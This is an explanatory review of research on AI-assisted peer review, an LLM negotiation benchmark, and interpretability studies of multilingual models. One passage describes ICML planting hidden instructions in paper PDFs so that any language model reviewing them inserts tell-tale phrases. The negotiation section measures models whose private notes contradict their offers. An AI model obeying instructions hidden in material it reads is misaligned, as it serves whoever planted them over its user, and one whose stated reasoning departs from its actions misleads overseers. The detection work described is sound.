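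A conference decides on each paper only once, so measuring the effect on acceptance required pairs of similar papers. For each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review, the team looked for papers with the same number of reviews, all human, and identical scores on all but one. A paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 could match one with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. From these candidates they chose the paper with the most similar abstract and review text. This produced 2,580 pairs, to which they fitted

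$$y_k = \alpha + \beta L_k + \gamma X_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the conference accepted paper *k*, $L_k$ is 1 if the paper had an AI-assisted review, and $X_k$ contains the variables used for matching. The coefficient β is the difference in acceptance rate. It came to 3.1 percentage points overall (p = 0.024) and 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6. Without an AI-assisted review, 73.6% of these borderline papers got in.

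The score difference could still come from differences between the reviewers. Reviewers who use ChatGPT to write a review may be short of time or new to the topic, and they might give higher scores even without it. Comparing reviews of the same paper does not control for this.

The acceptance result is much more fragile. According to the study's sensitivity analysis, it could lose significance for borderline papers if a hidden factor made one paper in each pair slightly more likely to get the AI-assisted review, at odds of about 52 to 48. Such factors are easy to imagine, since only about a fifth of the matched pairs shared a keyword. The estimates also don't rise steadily towards the acceptance threshold, as one might expect them to. They are 4.3 points for papers averaging 3 to 4 and 1.1 points for those averaging 4 to 5, and neither is significant.

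Later work supports the finding on scores. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences with a detector based on word frequencies. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews scored 0.25 points higher on papers with little LLM text and 0.63 points higher on LLM-assisted papers. The larger gap reflects paper quality rather than a preference for LLM text, because LLM-assisted reviews are more lenient towards weak papers in general and more of the LLM-assisted papers are weak. Russo Latona and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in papers that another reviewer gave the lowest possible score, where AI-assisted reviews scored 0.45 points higher than human ones.

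A randomised experiment at another conference, ICML 2026, provides only weak evidence against the ICLR finding. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost identical. But many reviewers ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under it admitted using a language model. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive policy. If that 15-point difference in use had the effect found at ICLR, it would change the average score by only about 0.02 points (0.15 × 0.14).

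### AI-written reviews since 2024

The share of AI-written reviews has grown. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and applied it unchanged to reviews from later years. It flagged almost no ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023, but 7.3% of those from 2024 and 20.0% of those from 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share flagged rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025.

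For the 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Emi's company sells the detector, but its labels have some outside support. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identified 58 cases in which authors accused an ICLR reviewer of submitting an AI-generated review, and Pangram had flagged 50 of them. But authors mostly notice blatant cases, so these are little evidence of how the detector handles human reviews that a model has polished.

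Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, built a detector that also checks whether a review makes the same points as AI-generated reviews of the same paper. On about 600 papers from ICLR 2026, it classified 5% of reviews as fully AI-generated, compared with 24% for Pangram's detector. Their estimates for any AI involvement are closer, at 66% for Sem-Detect and 56% for Pangram. The 5% is probably too low, since in tests Sem-Detect detected only about two thirds of the reviews written by unfamiliar models. It also misclassified 35% of purely human reviews as AI-polished, so its 66% is probably too high. A fifth seems a reasonable estimate for the share of reviews largely written by a model, but the true share could be quite different.

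*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML detected language model use without relying on writing style. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use a language model, and rejected 497 papers as a penalty. They put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. The method mostly catches people who give a chatbot the PDF and paste in its answer, which helps explain why so many more reviewers admitted to using a language model in the survey.

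### Negotiation as a test of language models

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests language models by having them bargain with each other. Most tests in 2023 were fixed sets of questions, which can leak into training data and show little about how a model behaves in a long exchange with a party that has different goals.

In the main example, one model represents a landlord and another a tenant. Each has a private table of its payoffs for every possible outcome. On each turn, a model writes a private note, which includes the offers it would accept, and then a public message. The game lasts at most ten rounds, and both sides get zero if they leave any issue unresolved.

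Rent is a distributive issue, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. It runs from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100, and each step moves one point from the tenant to the landlord. The length of the lease is a compatible issue. It runs from 6 to 36 months, and both sides gain a point for every extra three months, though neither knows this about the other. If both issues count equally, the maximum is 20 points, and dividing by 20 gives:

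| Deal | Landlord | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, 21 months | (5 + 5) / 20 = 0.50 | (5 + 5) / 20 = 0.50 |
| $1,000, 36 months | (5 + 10) / 20 = 0.75 | (5 + 10) / 20 = 0.75 |
| $1,500, 36 months | (10 + 10) / 20 = 1.00 | (0 + 10) / 20 = 0.50 |
| $1,000, no agreement on length | 0 | 0 |

Negotiators who split every difference get the first deal, although the second is better for both.

In integrative games, the sides care about the issues to different degrees, so they can also gain by trading. Suppose the landlord puts 80% of the weight on rent and 20% on how many days the tenant may sublet, and the tenant does the reverse. An even split on both gives each side 0.5. If the landlord gets the highest rent and the tenant all the subletting days, each gets 0.8. With weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ that sum to 1 for each side, the best equal outcome on distributive issues is

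$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)$$

The researchers recorded how often the models agreed and how much they earned, both across all games and across only those that ended in agreement. An agreement is "soft" if the models' private notes list the same acceptable offers, and "hard" if both models also state a set phrase. Instruction-following means keeping to word limits and using the required format for offers.

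They also measured two kinds of faithfulness. A landlord model is internally unfaithful if it writes in its notes that $1,100 is acceptable and then offers $900. It is externally unfaithful if it predicts that the tenant would accept $1,200 and then offers $1,000. The external measure is debatable, since a generous offer can be a sensible way to close a deal. Both measures compare only a model's notes with its messages, and notes that match the messages may not reflect how the model arrived at an offer.

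In self-play, a model negotiates with a copy of itself. When rent is the only issue, the average payoff after an agreement is always 0.5, so only the agreement rate is informative. In cross-play, different models negotiate with each other, which shows whether a model can handle an unfamiliar opponent.

The rankings are now out of date. GPT-4 always kept to the word limits and had the best faithfulness scores, but it reached soft agreement with itself in only 28% of games, compared with 61% for Claude 2. When it did agree, it often found the shared interest. In equal-weight games that mixed the two kinds of issue, like the one in the table, it averaged 0.72 out of a possible 0.75. In cross-play, the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 to GPT-4's 0.43 in purely competitive games. Meta's Llama 2 models reached no agreements in ten qualifying games.

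Some of these results depended on the set-up. GPT-4 kept haggling in ever smaller steps when the prompts didn't include the number of the negotiation round, and its agreement rate rose by almost 50% when they did. The researchers could also afford only about 15 runs per setting for GPT-4.

The method should stay useful longer than the rankings, since researchers can add issues or change the payoffs when the games become too easy. Some of the 2023 models couldn't complete games with more than two issues, so there was plenty of room to make the games harder. But cross-play scores depend on the opponents, so comparing models from different years requires old ones to stay available, and all the models that qualified were accessible only through paid services. Davidson and colleagues suggest a chess-style rating system, which would let researchers test a new model against a few cheap opponents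 and estimate how it would do against the rest. It is unclear whether the benchmark has found lasting use.

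## How multilingual models represent language, concepts and culture

Several of Veselovsky's papers since 2024 examine the numbers inside a model to study how it arrives at its output. The negotiation study judged models by what they wrote, which reveals little about that process. Three of the papers concern multilingual models, which learn mostly from English text but still do well in many other languages. A popular explanation was that such a model translates the question into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back.

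### Latents and the logit lens

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on Llama-2, Meta's family of open models. Llama-2's training text is 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The paper won the ACL award, and its four authors, all then at EPFL, share equal credit.

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector of thousands of numbers, then changes that vector layer by layer. The vector at an intermediate layer is called a latent. Each layer computes a vector from the latents of a token and the tokens before it, and adds it to that token's latent.

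After the last layer, the model compares the final token's latent *h* with a vector $u_t$ for every token *t* in its vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h}}$$

Latents have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can also apply this last step after an earlier layer to see which token would be most probable if the model stopped there. The LessWrong author nostalgebraist proposed this technique, the logit lens, in 2020.

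The method needs prompts with one obvious next token that belongs to only one language. "An" would not work, because it is a word in English, French and German. The main example lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank. The right answer is 花. In the early layers of the smallest model, the logit lens produces nothing sensible. In later layers it produces "flower", although the prompt contains no English, and near the end it produces 花.

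The same thing happened on average across 353 translation prompts and in all three sizes of Llama-2. It also happened when the models filled in a missing word in a sentence, and usually even when they only had to copy a word. The exception was copying Chinese words, where Chinese rose alongside English. The researchers had chosen only Chinese words that are a single token, while just 13% of the Russian words were, and they suspect that a word with its own token needs less of a detour through English.

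In the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, they distinguish three phases of translation into Chinese:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Fourteen bits correspond to an even spread over about 16,000 tokens, half of Llama-2's vocabulary, and one or two bits to a choice between two and four. Token energy measures how closely a latent lines up with the token vectors in general. Its square is

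$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t \, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t} \, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

so 100% would mean that the latent is as close to the token vectors as they typically are to one another.

Veselovsky and his coauthors base their main conclusion on the middle phase, where the latent's energy is still low. Most of the latent therefore points in directions that have no bearing on the next token and could hold other information, such as the context or the target language. If the model had simply translated "fleur" into "flower", they would expect the latent to look much more like a token. They conclude that the model works with concepts, that its representation of a flower happens to lie closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, and that English is therefore a pivot only in meaning, not in vocabulary.

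The formula for *P(t)* shows why this kind of lean can look like a complete switch to English. If the score for "flower" is 3 points above the score for 花, "flower" is about 20 times as likely as 花 ($e^3 \approx 20$).

The energy argument is suggestive but not very strong. Energy reaches only 30% in the last layers, where the model is certainly producing a Chinese token, so the case for concepts over English words depends on the difference between 20% and 30%. The logit lens also misses everything in a latent that doesn't affect the next token, which is most of it, according to the paper. The tasks involve single, simple words. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern as Llama-2, and so did translation into Estonian, though Llama-2 never correctly filled in a missing Estonian word.

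### Patching one prompt into another

The logit lens only reads latents, so it can't show whether the model uses the information found there. To test this, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They copied latents from one run of a model into another and observed how the output changed.

In their first experiment, the team gave Llama-2 7B two prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's latent from the book prompt into the lemon prompt at a single layer, and repeated this for each of the 32 layers. When they copied it at layer 11 or earlier, the model still output the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it output "limone", Italian for "lemon", and at later layers it output "libro", Italian for "book". The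 latent therefore encodes the output language by layer 12, a few layers before it encodes the concept.

Two hypotheses fit this order. Either the model represents the concept independently of any language, or it has only something like "German book" and needs a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To decide between them, the team averaged the latents for one concept across five input languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If a latent is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

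$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept $z_C$ comes through intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle of five different things, and translation should get worse.

When the team replaced the latents for the French word with the averaged ones, the model assigned the correct Chinese word a higher probability than it did with latents from a single prompt. Averaging several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement. The result held in five other models, including Aya 23, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. The averaged latents also worked in a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition, where the model described the concept about as well as when given the word itself.

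This is good evidence against the strict form of the second hypothesis. Milder entanglement is still possible, because if "German book" and "Dutch book" are close to each other, their average will be close to both. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also cite work by Fierro and colleagues on factual questions, where concept and language enter in the opposite order.

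The two papers are compatible, because a representation can be used for every language and still lie nearest to the English words. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on text that is 90% English.

### Tests on newer models

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that English plays a special role in these models, but they disagree about how much of this finding comes from the method. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the logit lens from single words to whole sentences, and *LinguaMap* (2026) cites their study as support for English-based processing. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), correct answers to maths problems emerged across the layers in much the same way in every language, and the latents for widely used languages were the most similar to those for English.

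The main challenge comes from *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026), also from EPFL, which applies three methods to the same latents. The first is the logit lens. The second is the tuned lens, which first learns a correction for each layer so that its latents predict the final output. Wendler's team had avoided the tuned lens because it could learn to turn an English-looking latent straight into the Chinese answer, hiding what they were looking for. The third method learns which region each language's latents usually occupy, then checks which region a new latent falls into, without decoding any words.

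On exam questions in many languages, the logit lens gave English far more weight than the third method did, and the third method already favoured the language of the question. The two methods differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. This seriously weakens the logit lens as proof that a model thinks in English. It matters less for the original paper, which had already concluded that the latents contain much more than an English word. The third method isn't neutral either, since a latent may resemble other Turkish latents because of spelling or tokenisation, not meaning.

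Bayazit and colleagues also repeated the word-translation test. English competed strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Training data seem to matter a great deal here, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier literature the same way. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), for example, researchers applied the logit lens to a model that reasons in Japanese and found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers on, even for a question in English. Alibaba's Qwen-3 showed many Chinese tokens.

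*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) also used patching. It took sentences that Gemma 3, a Google model, translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last latent from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, the output switched to English at layers 15 and 16 of 34. A latent from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the signal at these layers specifies the language but not the content. Content appeared at layer 17, where only a latent from the same sentence helped. In a reading test, accuracy with such a latent rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. The output switched to languages other than English only around layer 24. The order was the same in newer Qwen and Llama models.

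Qian and Scherrer describe the early signal as an English default. The switch alone doesn't prove that, because the prompts they copied from had asked for English. The delay for other languages is better evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the first patching experiment, in which Italian replaced Chinese before the concept arrived. The choice of languages may explain part of the difference, since some of the newer tests involve closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, which a model may take longer to tell apart than Italian and Chinese.

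### What colour is a pumpkin?

A model whose concepts lean towards English may also give answers that lean towards the United States. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), written after Veselovsky moved to Princeton, begins with the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question specified Japan. The model has the local knowledge but doesn't use it unless the question mentions the place.

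Veselovsky and his colleagues call this the explicit–implicit localization gap. For Turkish, it is the probability that a model gives the Turkish answer when an English question begins with "I live in Turkey", minus the probability that it gives that answer when the question is in Turkish and names no country. They measured the gap with nearly 12,000 two-option questions on names, cities and customs in Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. It was above 10 percentage points for most models and languages and reached 68 points for Aya in Bengali. The gap was smaller in larger models. It was 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version, and it fell from 37 to 20 between the small and large Llama 3.1.

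Some of this gap has little to do with culture. The comparison changes the language as well as the context, so a model that reads Bengali badly will show a large gap. GPT-4o also refused 64% of the questions about cities when it had no context, which seems sensible, since the task was to guess where the user lives. Once the user has mentioned living in Turkey, choosing Istanbul over Chicago takes very little cultural knowledge.

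Mentioning the country has drawbacks. The team had models write 30 answers to each of 24 open requests, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish. When the prompt included the country, the answers became more alike, as the crowd workers' ChatGPT summaries had been. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in the smaller Gemma 2, but hardly at all in GPT-4o. The answers also became more stereotyped, as judged by GPT-4o.

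The alternative they tried is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's latents to push its output towards a chosen property. They first used patching to find where localisation happens in the smaller Gemma 2, which turned out to be roughly layers 23 to 30. They then took the average latent at a layer *j* over prompts that mention the country ($D^+$) and subtracted the average over the same prompts without it ($D^-$):

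$$v^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(j)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(j)}(x)$$

While the model writes, they add this vector to its latents at the same layer, with a strength α that was usually 2:

$$\tilde{h}^{(j)}(x) = h^{(j)}(x) + \alpha v^{(j)}$$

The table gives the share of answers that fit the local culture. CulturalBench is an existing set of questions about customs, and OpenAI's o1-preview model generated the set listed above it.

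| Questions | No country named | Steered | Steered with a vector from names only | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 75% | 91% |
| Customs (o1-preview) | 56% | 61% | 64% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 77% | 86% |

Surprisingly, a vector made only from questions about names also helps with questions about cities, which suggests that the model has some general representation of a user's culture. But steering works best on questions that amount to guessing where the user lives. On CulturalBench, which comes closest to testing cultural knowledge, steering recovers less than 2 of the 11 points.

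The vector might also work only by steering the model away from the American option. To check this, the team gave the model five options from five countries and steered it with the average vector of the cultures other than the one being tested. The share of Russian answers to Russian questions still rose from 29% to 57%, but the French share rose only from 23% to 29%. Naming the country gave shares of about 90% for Russian and 86% for French.

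In open-ended writing, steered answers were nearly as varied as those without any context. GPT-4o judged them less stereotyped than explicitly prompted answers in every language but French, and more faithful to the culture in every language but Turkish, although many of these differences are within the margin of error. The faithfulness scores can usefully be checked against the paper's samples. When asked for a traditional dance, the model described the dabke, from the Levant, with the Turkish vector, and Bharatanatyam, from Tamil Nadu in India, with the Bangladeshi vector. Steering seems to produce answers from the right region more reliably than from the right country. Veselovsky and colleagues say that a proper test would ask people from those cultures.

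### Numbers and likely answers

Two more papers from 2025, both written with the Princeton cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, examine other cases where what a model has learned from text interferes with its answers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models how similar pairs of numbers are, and found that the answers reflected both closeness in value and similarity in spelling. A model asked to replace a solution of 785 parts per million might therefore choose a test tube with 685 over one with 791. Llama 3.1 8B made this kind of mistake in 37% of three-digit cases and GPT-4o in 0.02%.

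*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in which a model gives a common answer instead of the correct one. For example, Llama 3 8B decoded every letter of "infidel" correctly in a simple cipher and then wrote "infield". Telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge helped on some tasks, and light fine-tuning helped more consistently. Fine-tuning helped even with answers that were not in the training examples, which suggests the model already had the information it needed.
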